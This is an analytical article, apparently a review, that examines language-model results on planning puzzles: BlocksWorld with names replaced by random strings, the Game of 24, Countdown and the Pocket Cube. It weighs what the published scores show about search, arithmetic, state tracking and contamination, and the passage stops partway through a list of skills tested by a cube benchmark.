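Corrêa and colleagues ran all 360 of their competition-style tasks a second time with random strings in place of every name.

| Model | BlocksWorld, ordinary (of 45) | BlocksWorld, obfuscated | All eight kinds, ordinary (of 360) | All eight kinds, obfuscated | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
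| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 | 245 | 231 | −6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 tasks, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 234 with either set of names. Many of these tasks are far larger than anything in PlanBench, where GPT-4 solved no problems with random names unless the prompt included an example. At least the best language models can therefore now plan even when the words are unfamiliar.

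On BlocksWorld itself, replacing ordinary names with random ones no longer has a clear effect on the Gemini models. Gemini 3 Pro solved four more tasks with random names, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved three fewer. Each model had only one attempt at each of the 45 tasks, so differences of that size could easily be chance. DeepSeek-R1, however, solved 19 tasks with ordinary names and three with random ones, so a strong result for one reasoning model is weak evidence about another.

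Names still matter more in some of the other problems. In Floortile, where robots paint patterns on a floor without stepping on wet tiles, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 26 solved tasks to 13 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 25 to 18.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote substantially more reasoning on the obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. It may therefore have failed some of them because it ran out of tokens.

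### Recognising the puzzle under the disguise

A model can also do well on a disguised problem by recognizing the puzzle. If it was trained on thousands of BlocksWorld solutions, it might detect that one of the four unknown actions undoes another, that only one object can be in a certain condition at a time, and that the objects form chains. It could then easily apply the usual method of putting everything on the table and building upwards.

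Corrêa and colleagues could read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning text, which shows that the model consistently identified four of the eight kinds of problem behind the random strings: BlocksWorld, Floortile, Transport and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. It never identified the other four, Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner.

This weakens obfuscation as a test of planning from the rules alone. A model may recognize the same structure under different names, which is a real and useful ability, and then apply a remembered recipe instead of working out a plan for an unfamiliar problem. A high score on disguised BlocksWorld could come from either method.

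The four kinds that Gemini didn't recognise are better evidence. If recognition explained its small overall loss, it should have done much worse on these.

| | Ordinary | Obfuscated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recognised** | **104** | **97** | **−7** |
| BlocksWorld | 34 | 31 | −3 |
| Floortile | 25 | 18 | −7 |
| Sokoban | 15 | 14 | −1 |
| Transport | 30 | 34 | +4 |
| **Not recognised** | **141** | **134** | **−7** |
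| Childsnack | 44 | 40 | −4 |
| Miconic | 36 | 35 | −1 |
| Rovers | 16 | 15 | −1 |
| Spanner | 45 | 44 | −1 |

The net loss was seven tasks in each group. Recognising the puzzle gave Gemini no visible advantage, and Corrêa and colleagues reasonably conclude that its ability is more than recall of known problems.

This evidence calls for some caution because the two repetitive problems, Childsnack and Spanner, account for 84 of the 134 disguised tasks solved in the second group. Gemini might also use what it learned from a similar problem without naming that problem in its reasoning. But the results on Miconic, which is about running a lift, and Rovers support the same conclusion, even though Gemini solved only about a third of the Rovers tasks under either set of names.

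### Replacing the names a few at a time

Most studies compare ordinary names with fully disguised ones. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) instead replaced the names of facts and actions in steps. They used the same 40 BlocksWorld problems at each step, so the shortest plans stayed the same length.

| Names replaced | Problems solved | 95% confidence interval |
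|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 52.0% to 79.9% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 47.0% to 75.8% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 32.9% to 62.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 24.2% to 53.0% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 26.3% to 55.4% |

The number of problems solved fell from 27 to 16. The last two rows differ by only one problem, so the apparent recovery is too small to be meaningful. The intervals for the first and last rows overlap slightly, but they were calculated as if the two rows were separate samples. Both rows used the same problems, so comparing the results problem by problem would be more precise.

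The experiment is useful because it suggests that performance declines gradually, with no sudden collapse. But it provides little evidence about current models, because it tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, and Debnath and colleagues make no claim about stronger ones. They limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, a small fraction of what Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used. They also told Qwen to return only the list of actions, and counted any line that was not a properly written action as a failure. These restrictions gave Qwen little chance to write out the states as it went along.

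Another result in the same paper shows how unstable scores on 40 problems can be. In a separate comparison, Qwen solved 30% of ordinary problems and 35% of Mystery problems. Debnath and colleagues generated the two sets independently, so this doesn't contradict the controlled experiment. But Qwen scored 67.5% on one set of ordinary BlocksWorld problems and 30% on another, a larger difference than renaming produced. The renaming experiment used 40 problems that a simple search program had already solved within a small budget, so they were probably easier.

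### Bad planning or harder reading?

Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole decline to how easily the model can interpret the names. Only the names changed, but they affect several parts of the task. A model could fail because it can't plan without familiar words, because it misunderstands the rules, or because it loses track of which string means what.

Each random name in the 2024 prompts has 16 characters. A model has to remember what each name stands for, find it in a long list of similar strings and copy it exactly. One wrong character makes the action invalid, which can ruin an otherwise good plan. Qwen always attempted an answer, and its extra failures came from a rising number of badly written and illegal actions. A badly written action may be only a copying mistake, while an illegal one may come from bad planning or from losing track of the state.

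GPT-4's failures in 2023 involved more than copying errors. A plan with one misspelt action would still have been a good draft for LPG to repair, but GPT-4's drafts did not help LPG at all. The dictionary should also have made the rules easier to understand, and it helped only a little. However, using it added two translations to a task that GPT-4 already found hard, so even this result does not isolate planning.

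PlanBench's plan execution test, in which the model only has to predict the result of a given plan, could better separate these explanations. If a model did well on this test with random names but still couldn't produce plans, that would be much stronger evidence that it fails at planning. If it did badly on both, the low planning score would be hard to interpret.

In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people one ordinary BlocksWorld problem each. Thirty-nine found a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were optimal, though participants weren't asked for the shortest plan. The study did not include Mystery BlocksWorld, so we would need results from another study to tell how much people's performance depends on the names.

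Older research suggests that people's performance could depend heavily on the wording. In 1985 the psychologists Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon compared versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, that had the same structure but different stories. People took up to 16 times as long on some versions as on others. The researchers attributed much of the difference to how hard the rules were to learn and apply, and to how much people had to hold in memory. The stories changed more than single words, so the comparison with Mystery BlocksWorld is loose. Still, a person or model that can plan may work more slowly on a disguised problem, and both o1-preview and Gemini 3.1 Pro used more time or more text on the disguised problems.

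Another way to reduce the load is to have a program keep track of the objects, while the model still has to understand the rules and find a method. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller Gemini models to write Python programs that solve any problem of a given kind. They then ran the programs on 90 test problems for each of ten kinds. For the version without meaningful names, they used short codes such as "o1" and "p2", which are much easier to copy than random strings.

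Removing meaningful names had mixed effects. Programs that guided a search by estimating how far a state was from the goal solved at least three more problems on three of the ten kinds of problem and at least three fewer on two. Programs that chose the next action directly did better on one kind and worse on two. Programs written from meaningless codes still solved every problem in three of the ten kinds.

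BlocksWorld was one of the two kinds of problem where the programs that chose actions did worse once the names lost their meaning. With ordinary names, the selected program solved all 90 problems. The drop can't come from forgetting where the blocks are, because the computer tracked them. Ordinary names may have helped the models recall the standard method, which is easy to turn into a program. The drop may also have been bad luck, since Chen and colleagues kept only the best program for each kind of problem, and a single flaw in that program could affect many of the 90 results.

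## Does the Game of 24 measure arithmetic or search?

In the Game of 24, the player has to make 24 from four numbers with the four basic operations, using each number exactly once and putting brackets anywhere. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, turned this card game into a standard test for language models. Their example is 4, 9, 10 and 13, which takes three steps:

| Step | Numbers left |
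|---|---|
| start | 4, 9, 10, 13 |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 |
| 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 |

The solution as one expression is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). In planning terms, the state is the set of remaining numbers, and an action replaces two of them with their sum, difference, product or quotient.

The arithmetic is easy, and the hard part is choosing which numbers to combine. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player who starts with 4 + 9 = 13 has added correctly but can no longer win, because 10, 13 and 13 cannot make 24. A few puzzles also require fractions as intermediate results. For example, the only way to make 24 from 4, 4, 7 and 7 is to multiply 4 − 4/7 by 7.

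### A small tree and a public set of puzzles

Four numbers form six pairs. Each pair can be combined in six ways, because order matters for subtraction and division, so there are 36 possible first steps. The remaining three numbers form three pairs and allow 18 steps, and the last two numbers allow six. That makes at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) gives 1,152 because it counts only four ways to combine each pair.

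A short program can try all of these in a fraction of a second. A model that can write and run code can therefore solve the puzzle without any skill at choosing steps, so a test of the model's own search has to forbid code.

Yao and colleagues took their puzzles from the website 4nums.com, which ranks 1,362 of them by how long people take to solve them. They tested on puzzles 901 to 1,000, which are fairly hard, and later studies have mostly used the same ones. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which measures how much scores vary between runs, also uses this set.

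There are 1,820 different sets of four numbers from 1 to 13, the range on playing cards, and 1,362 of them have a solution. The website therefore lists every solvable puzzle of this kind. A new puzzle would need larger numbers or a different target, so contamination is hard to avoid.

### How Tree of Thoughts plays the game

A model that writes a single chain of thought is usually stuck with its first step. In Tree of Thoughts, GPT-4 proposed and judged several possible steps, and an ordinary program managed the search:

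1. The program gives GPT-4 the numbers left and asks for possible next steps. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, the replies include 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13, and 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13.
2. For each resulting set of numbers, the program asks GPT-4 whether 24 is still within reach. GPT-4 tries a few combinations and answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". For 10, 13 and 13, it gets 39 and 36, notes that the numbers are too big and correctly answers "impossible". The program asks three times and combines the answers into a score.
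3. The program keeps the five sets with the best scores and repeats the process until each line has had three steps.

The judgements only have to be roughly right, because a good partial solution can be kept without ranking first. Yao and colleagues ran the experiment in May 2023 and compared the method with several simpler ones. Some of the simpler methods relied on an outside check that identified correct answers.

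| Method (GPT-4, May 2023) | Puzzles solved | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% | no |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% | no |
| Most common answer from 100 chains of thought | 9.0% | no |
| Direct answer, then up to 10 rounds of correction | 27% | yes |
| Direct answer, best of 100 | 33% | yes |
| Chain of thought, best of 100 | 49% | yes |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one set | 45% | no |
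| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five sets | 74% | no |

If every chain of thought had a 4% chance of success on every puzzle, 100 attempts per puzzle would solve about 98% of the puzzles. The actual best-of-100 score was 49%, so GPT-4 failed all 100 attempts on about half of the puzzles and succeeded much more than 4% of the time on some of the others. Tree of Thoughts must have solved many of the puzzles on which all 100 attempts failed.

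Yao and colleagues also looked for the step at which each attempt could no longer succeed. About 60% of the chains of thought had failed after the first step, or effectively after its first three words, such as "4 + 9", before GPT-4 had calculated any result. Most of its failures therefore came from poor choices of numbers and operations rather than from arithmetic.

### Later scores

Models from 2024 and early 2025 did far better than GPT-4, although their scores depend heavily on the method. The figures below come from Yu and colleagues, *MDToC* (2025), *FINEREASON* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *MIRAGE* (2026). *MDToC* compares several ways of prompting, *FINEREASON* is a set of puzzles that also tests single steps, and *MIRAGE* has a model approach a problem from one or more chosen perspectives.

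| Model | Method | Puzzles solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | chain of thought, any of 20 answers | 23% | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | Tree of Thoughts | 21% | Yu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | chain of thought | 9% | *MDToC* |
| GPT-4o | chain of thought, any of 20 answers | 59% | Yu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Tree of Thoughts | 88% | *MDToC* |
| o1 | chain of thought, no code | 54.1% | Chen, Xu and colleagues |
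| o1-mini | any of 20 answers | 94% | Yu and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | chain of thought, no code | 83.7% | Chen, Xu and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | chosen perspectives | 99.2% | *MIRAGE* |

The studies did not all use the same hundred puzzles, so small differences mean little, and large ones mostly reflect the method. GPT-4o scored 9% with chain of thought in one study and 59% in another that counted a puzzle as solved if any of 20 answers was correct. o1-mini had the same advantage when it scored 94%, since Yu and colleagues write that they sampled 20 solutions for every method. This probably explains much of its lead over o1, a larger model in the same family.

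Tree search also needs a capable model. It raised GPT-4o's score to 88%, but on the much smaller Llama 3 8B it did slightly worse than 20 separate chains of thought. If the model never proposes the right step, or rates it as hopeless, the search program has no correct step to keep.

Gemini 2.0 Flash is an ordinary language model, yet it beat o1 and its own reasoning version, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which solved 48.0%. Chen, Xu and colleagues take such reversals as a sign that scores on whole puzzles are unreliable. The 99.2% in *MIRAGE* comes from a single run but leaves almost no room for improvement. If a model from early 2025 can solve nearly every puzzle with a little help, the Game of 24 can no longer distinguish between the best models of 2026.

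### Can a model check its own answers?

Tree of Thoughts relies on the model's judgement of partial solutions. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4's judgement of complete ones. GPT-4 proposed an answer, then judged whether it was correct in response to a second prompt. If GPT-4 rejected the answer, its criticism and all the earlier attempts went into a new prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, a program that is always right checked the answers, which for the Game of 24 means evaluating the expression.

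They did the same with the ordinary and Mystery versions of BlocksWorld and with graph colouring, where the solver must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Each test had 100 problems.

| | One answer | GPT-4 checks | Program says only "wrong" | Program names the first error | 15 separate tries | 25 separate tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
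| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| BlocksWorld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery BlocksWorld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

In the last two columns, GPT-4 got the original prompt each time with no feedback, and the program picked out a correct answer if there was one.

Checking its own answers did not help GPT-4 on the Game of 24, even though it judged solutions fairly well. It gave the right verdict on 87% of 4,100 proposed solutions, accepting 10.4% of the wrong ones and rejecting 20.7% of the right ones. But only about five of every 100 first answers would be correct. GPT-4 would accept four of those and about ten of the 95 wrong ones, so most of the answers it approved would be wrong. Every further round would give it another chance to approve a wrong answer.

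GPT-4 made the opposite error in graph colouring, rejecting 95.8% of the correct colourings and going on to worse ones. BlocksWorld is the exception, as self-checking raised the score there from 40% to 55%.

GPT-4 sometimes did the arithmetic correctly and still gave the wrong verdict. When an expression equaled 24, the model calculated 24 in 81.6% of cases but accepted the expression in only 79.1%.

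Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from having many guesses and a reliable checker, and that the content of the feedback matters little. The Game of 24 results fit this conclusion fairly well. GPT-4 solved only two more puzzles when told the value of its wrong expression than when told only that the answer was wrong. Both kinds of feedback beat 15 separate tries, by eight and ten puzzles, so seeing its earlier failures may have helped GPT-4 a little. The conclusion fits BlocksWorld badly, because naming the first error there raised the score from 60% to 87%.

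These results seem to conflict with the success of Tree of Thoughts, which used the same model's judgement and no outside check. The difference is probably in how each method uses that judgement. Tree of Thoughts has the model judge two or three remaining numbers, which is easier than judging a complete expression, and it needs only a rough ranking. In the self-checking loop, the attempt ends as soon as the model mistakenly judges an expression correct.

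### How hard is the search?

Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, measured the difficulty of the search itself using *width*, a concept from classical planning. Width depends on how new each state is compared with the states the search has already visited. A state's *novelty* is the size of the smallest combination of facts that is true in it and was not true in any earlier state. If no earlier state contained a 6, the state 6, 9, 13 has a novelty of 1. If each of its facts has appeared before but 6 and 9 have never appeared together, its novelty is 2.

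A width-based search discards every state whose novelty is above some limit *k*. The width of a puzzle is the smallest *k* at which the search finds a solution. If the width is low, a program can solve the puzzle while ignoring most of the search tree.

The Game of 24 has an average width of 1.74, and no puzzle that Hamm and Ajanovic examined has a width above 3. The average tree contains 3,698 states, including intermediate ones, and the search can discard 88.2% of them. Many standard planning problems have similarly low widths when a planner works on their goals one at a time.

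By this measure the Game of 24 is easy for search programs, so that kind of difficulty does not explain GPT-4's low scores in 2023. But even with a low width, the solver does not know which first step is right. It still has to visit a few hundred states and remember what each contained, which is simple for a program and laborious for a model writing everything out as text. Pruning is of practical use in methods such as Tree of Thoughts, which call a model several times for every state. Hamm and Ajanovic propose asking the model itself whether a state is new. Their figures for the Game of 24 come from exact calculation, so they show how much pruning is possible but not how well a model would do it.

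### Playing without code

People rarely search hundreds of states either. They look for useful relationships, for instance by setting aside a 6 and trying to make 4 from the other three numbers. *A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, 2025) tested whether models can do the same.

In a first test, around the start of 2025, five chat models attempted 25 problems in each of four areas. Every model scored at least 86% on basic arithmetic. On the Game of 24, which needs only the same four operations, scores ranged from 11% to 73%, the highest being o1's. This is good evidence that arithmetic was not the main obstacle, although the weaker models miscalculated some expressions that they would probably have got right if given them in isolation.

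In June 2025, they tested three newer reasoning models on the same 25 puzzles and 25 harder ones, and made sure the models used no code. Each score is an average over three runs.

| Model | Easier puzzles | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 65% |
| o3 | 85% | 22% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 62% | 32% |

The most common mistake was declaring a puzzle unsolvable, though every puzzle had a solution. The models broke the rules less often and made fewer calculation errors than the earlier models, except in very long chains of reasoning on the harder puzzles.

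Rahman and Mishra conclude that trial-and-error search remains a persistent challenge for language models, but the set-up may have lowered the scores. Each model received 25 puzzles in one prompt, with the harder set following in the same conversation. Once a model had called one puzzle impossible, it became more likely to say the same of later ones, which could not happen if it got each puzzle separately. The harder set also adds only 21 new puzzles, because three of its puzzles appear twice and another appears in the easier set. The results show that o3 and DeepSeek R1 gave up too easily under these conditions, but they don't establish a general inability to search.

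### From 24 to Countdown

Researchers who want a harder version often use Countdown, named after a British television programme that has run since 1982. *(The Final) Countdown* (Alliot, 2015) describes how contestants combine six numbers, drawn from two sets of 1 to 10 plus 25, 50, 75 and 100, to reach a target. Research versions vary the target and the number of inputs. The Game of 24 is the special case with four inputs and a target of 24.

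Counting in the same way as before, *n* numbers allow at most

3^(*n*−1) × *n*! × (*n*−1)!

sequences of steps, where *n*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*.

| Numbers | Possible sequences |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3,888 |
| 5 | 233,280 |
| 6 | about 21 million |
| 10 | about 26,000 million million |

New puzzles are also plentiful. *ChainSearch* (2026) uses the six-number version and reports about 12 million solvable puzzles. Writing out a full search quickly becomes impractical. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) reports that doing so for five numbers can take 60,000 tokens, so a model has to be selective.

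*Seemingly Simple Planning Problems are Computationally Challenging* (Katz, Kokel and Sreedharan, 2025) proved that Countdown is NP-complete. A program can check a proposed solution quickly, but as with finding the shortest plans in BlocksWorld, nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. The proof concerns lists of numbers that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply to puzzles with only four numbers. Larger puzzles are also not always harder in practice. Katz and colleagues found that conventional search did worse from around eight numbers and recovered at around 20. They don't explain why, but long lists may have so many solutions that a program soon finds one.

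The next experiment compared the usual Game of 24 puzzles with newly generated Countdown puzzles of the same size. It tested versions of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek, and a puzzle counted as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeded.

| Method | Model | Game of 24 | New puzzles with four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Qwen | 6% | 2% |
| | Llama | 7% | 2% |
| | DeepSeek | 38% | 5% |
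| Chain of thought | Qwen | 8% | 2% |
| | Llama | 32% | 7% |
| | DeepSeek | 48% | 13% |
| Tree of Thoughts | Qwen | 83% | 28% |
| | Llama | 90% | 40% |
| | DeepSeek | 77% | 20% |

Every score fell sharply, and all three methods stayed below 10% on puzzles with more than four numbers. In the method that did best overall, the model writes a search program once and the computer runs it on every puzzle.

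Katz and colleagues attribute the drop to contamination, since the original puzzles have been online for years. That is plausible, but the new puzzles also have fewer solutions, so they would be harder even for a model that had seen neither set. The target matters too, because 24 has unusually many factors, whereas a prime such as 47 can't be reached by multiplying two smaller whole numbers. A fairer test of contamination would match the new puzzles to the old ones by the size of their numbers and how many solutions they have.

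The models in this comparison were also ordinary language models from around 2024. The April 2026 revision of the paper still describes Countdown as extremely challenging for existing language-model methods, but these scores can't show how well a 2026 reasoning model would do.

Other researchers train models specifically for Countdown. *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) reports 98.9% on four-number puzzles after seven million training steps. The best model in *Breaking Diffusion* (2026) solved 44.4% of five-number puzzles, compared with 7.4% for LLaMA-13B, a much larger general model trained on the same puzzles. These results reflect the training method more than the abilities of general models. Some versions also require the player to use every number, while others let the player leave some out.

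### Telling the errors apart

A wrong answer can come from bad arithmetic, bad search or bad judgement of a partial result. It can also come from losing track of which numbers are left. Because the tree is so small, a program can work out from any state whether 24 is still possible, and can therefore classify each step. These are examples for 4, 9, 10 and 13:

| What the model writes | What the program finds | Kind of error |
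|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 5 | the equation is false | arithmetic |
| 13 − 9 = 4, then 13 − 10 = 3 | the 13 is no longer available | tracking the state |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | the equation is true, but 10, 13 and 13 cannot make 24 | search |
| "4, 4 and 10 cannot make 24" | they can | judgement |

The first error matters most, because a bad choice early on can cause a different kind of error later. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an example from Countdown. A model had to make 406 from 261, 278, 194 and 229, and wrote 261 + 278 − 229 + 194 = 406. The left side is actually 504. The model had picked the wrong combination and then written the target after the equals sign, which makes the mistake look like bad addition. Subtracting 278 instead of 229 would have given 406.

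*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found the same pattern in models trained on Countdown. Even with the method that planned ahead best, the last equation was true only 54.8% of the time on average, compared with 42.3% for the next best method. The paper's explanation is that a dead end doesn't show in the models' output until the last step, where only a false equation can reach the target. Counting every false equation as an arithmetic error would therefore misclassify many failures of search.

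Katz and colleagues' error counts show a similar mixture. When their models used Tree of Thoughts, two kinds of error made up 68% to 95% of the total, depending on the model. The models either ended on the wrong number, which could come from any of the causes above, or used a number that was not available, which is a failure to track the state.

Researchers can also remove some of the causes in advance. In the Countdown experiments in *LLM-First Search* (Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu, 2025), the program lists every legal step and calculates the result, so the model only has to choose. Chen, Xu and colleagues instead tested judgement and choice separately. They took 500 states from Game of 24 trees and asked models whether each could still lead to a solution. In a second test, they gave the model the correct answer to that question and asked for the next move, which meant going back a step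 if the state could not lead to a solution.

| Model | Judging the state | Choosing the next move | Whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.4% | 14.2% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.6% | 23.0% | 15.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.2% | 39.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.4% | 54.6% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 96.0% | 48.6% | 48.0% |
| o1 | 97.4% | 86.6% | 54.1% |

Guessing would give 50% on the first test. GPT-4o judged states fairly well but chose badly even when it knew whether the state was hopeless, so its main weakness seems to have been search. The published rates imply that it wrongly rejected 76 of 250 good states but missed only 11 of 250 hopeless ones. That is risky in a tree search because, as Herr and colleagues point out, a fixed rule for discarding states can drop a promising line too early.

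Scores for choosing a single move can understate how well a model plays the game. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 83.7% of whole puzzles but made the right single move only 54.6% of the time. The single-move test requires the model to make exactly one move and not return to a state it has already tried, so a model that jumps straight to a full solution fails the test even though it can play the game.

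## What does solving a Rubik's Cube show about spatial reasoning?

The usual Rubik's Cube test has a search tree about as small as that of the Game of 24, but each step is much harder to carry out. A step in the Game of 24 combines two numbers in a short list, while one turn of even the smallest cube moves half of its 24 coloured stickers, and the solver has to know where each one goes. This is why researchers usually treat the cube as a test of spatial reasoning, the ability to work out how parts are arranged in space and what happens when they move.

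### A cube written as text

In the standard notation, a letter names the face to turn: U (upper), D (down), F (front), B (back), L (left) or R (right). A letter alone means a quarter turn clockwise, as seen looking straight at that face. An apostrophe makes the turn anticlockwise, and a 2 makes it a half turn.

*Everything of Thoughts* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) represents a 2×2×2 cube as six 2×2 grids of digits, with one digit for each colour. The table below starts from the paper's solved cube and applies the moves U and then R. A stroke separates the two rows of each face.

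| Face | Solved | After U | After U, then R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 00 / 00 | 00 / 00 | 01 / 02 |
| Front | 22 / 22 | 11 / 22 | 13 / 23 |
| Down | 33 / 33 | 33 / 33 | 35 / 34 |
| Left | 44 / 44 | 22 / 44 | 22 / 44 |
| Right | 11 / 11 | 55 / 11 | 15 / 15 |
| Back | 55 / 55 | 44 / 55 | 04 / 05 |

The first turn is easy to follow because the top row of each side face moves to the next face. The second turn is harder to follow. The right-hand column of the front moves to the upper face, and the right-hand column of the bottom moves to the front. The left-hand column of the back, which reads 4, 5 from top to bottom, moves to the bottom face, where it reads 5, 4. The stickers on the right face also rotate.

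The order of the turns matters too. R followed by U would leave 00 / 22 on the upper face instead of 01 / 02. To solve the cube in the last column, the solver has to undo the turns in reverse order, with R′ and then U′.

### The Pocket Cube and the full cube

Yu and colleagues took their cube problems from Ding and colleagues, so the "Rubik's Cube" in their results is the 2×2×2 Pocket Cube. Ding and colleagues made the problems by applying five random moves to a solved cube. They used 1,000 cubes for training and 183 for testing. Every cube can be solved in four turns or fewer.

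The solver may turn only the upper, right and front faces, each in three ways, which gives nine possible turns. That is enough because turning the left face of a 2×2×2 cube has the same effect as turning the right face, except that the whole cube ends up facing a different way. A solver that never turns the same face twice running has nine choices for the first turn and six for each later one, so there are

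9 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,944

sequences of four turns. Adding the shorter sequences brings the total to 2,331. There can't be more than 2,331 different cubes at this level of difficulty, ignoring which way round the cube is held. The training and test cubes both come from this small pool, so a system trained on the first set may already have met many cubes equivalent to those in the second.

The Pocket Cube has 7! × 3⁶ = 3,674,160 arrangements and never needs more than 11 turns. *CubeBench* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the full 3×3×3 cube has more than 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements and never needs more than 20 turns. A score on cubes that need four turns or fewer therefore covers only a tiny part of the puzzle most people have in mind.

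### Whose score is it?

Ding and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone and in combination with a search program.

| Method (2023) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1.09% | 1.09% |
| Chain of thought | 0% | 1.09% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping three states | 17.49% | 19.57% |
| Search program, then the model | 45.36% | 45.90% |
| The same, with up to one revision | 74.32% | 77.60% |
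| The same, with up to three revisions | 84.70% | 83.61% |

GPT-4 solved two of 183 cubes (1.09%). When a cube is one turn from solved, a random turn solves it one time in nine, so two successes are no evidence of skill.

The search program uses a neural network with about a million parameters, far fewer than a language model has. The network learns from the training cubes to estimate how promising each turn is and how far a cube is from being solved. Using these estimates, the program tries 20 sequences of turns before choosing each turn. It then adds its chosen turns, and the cube's state after each one, to the prompt, and the language model gives the final answer. In a revision, the language model identifies the step where the plan went wrong, and the program searches again from just before that step, now trying 500 sequences per turn.

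The program alone solved 46.44% of the cubes. Adding GPT-4 without revision barely changed that rate, which suggests that GPT-4 mostly copied the plan. The large gains came with revision, which Ding and colleagues take as evidence that the search and the language model complement each other.

Much of the gain could have come from something other than GPT-4. The revision prompt states that the plan has failed, so GPT-4 doesn't have to discover this itself. The number of calls to GPT-4 also suggests that only failed plns were revised. With one revision allowed, GPT-4 needed an average of 1.54 calls per cube. One call gives the final answer, and the remaining 0.54 matches the 54% of cubes on which the search program had failed. The second search was also 25 times as large as the first. Measuring GPT-4's contribution would require giving the program 500 lines of play from the start and comparing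 the results.

In the same paper, Ding and colleagues tested the models more directly by removing the last step from the program's plan and having the language model supply it. GPT-4 solved 6.01% of the cubes and GPT-3.5 solved 5.46%. If the program's plan was right for about 46% of cubes and the model picked the last turn at random from the nine possible, the result would be about 5%. GPT-4 apparently could not solve a cube that was one turn from solved. The 83.61% therefore mainly measures the search program, which would explain why the weaker GPT-3.5 did just as well.

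### A fault in the prompt

GPT-4's low score also calls for some caution, because the prompt printed in the paper is inconsistent. The rules describe each turn correctly, but in the worked example that follows, an R turn changes the face labelled "Left", which is impossible.

The errors come from the labels, since all three turns in the example are correct if "Front" is really the right face, "Down" the front, "Left" the bottom and "Right" the left. Ding and colleagues do not say whether the test cubes had the same wrong labels. If they did, a model that followed the written rules exactly would have failed on most cubes. The search program would have been unaffected because it works on the cube itself, not the text. GPT-4 may therefore have been somewhat better at the puzzle than the 1% figure suggests, although the same models also do badly on other tasks that require tracking many changes.

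### Training a model to choose turns

Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on only 15 of the cubes. They counted a cube as solved if any of ten answers worked.

| Model and method (2025) | Cubes solved |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, chain of thought | 0% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 1.09% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to imitate correct solutions | 1.82% |
| Llama 3 8B, with the search program of Ding and colleagues | 4.92% |
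| Llama 3 8B, trained with Yu and colleagues' method | 10.87% |

The best result is about 20 cubes solved out of 183. Ten random attempts at a cube that needs four turns would solve it about 0.5% of the time, so the trained model had probably learned something. A breakdown by the number of turns needed would show how much of the score comes from the easiest cubes.

The model learned to choose turns, but it never had to work out where the stickers went, because a simulator updated the cube after each turn and gave it the new state. During training, the model also received a larger reward for any turn that reduced the exact number of turns remaining to solve the cube. This feedback gave far more help than a list of correct solutions does. Imitating solutions taught Llama 3 8B very little, and Ding and colleagues had already found that LLaMA-2-13B solved no cubes after that kind of training.

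The 4.92% is odd, since the search program had solved 46% of the cubes by itself. Perhaps the small model made mistakes when writing out many of the correct plans. If so, a model may fail even to copy turns from its prompt.

### Five skills for models that see images

Two benchmarks from December 2025 have almost the same name. The first is by Anand and Shareghi (2025), in *Cube Bench*, and is for models that accept images as well as text. It divides the task into five skills:

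1. reconstructing the faces of the cube from images and text;
2. choosing the best next turn;
3. predicting the result of a turn without making it;
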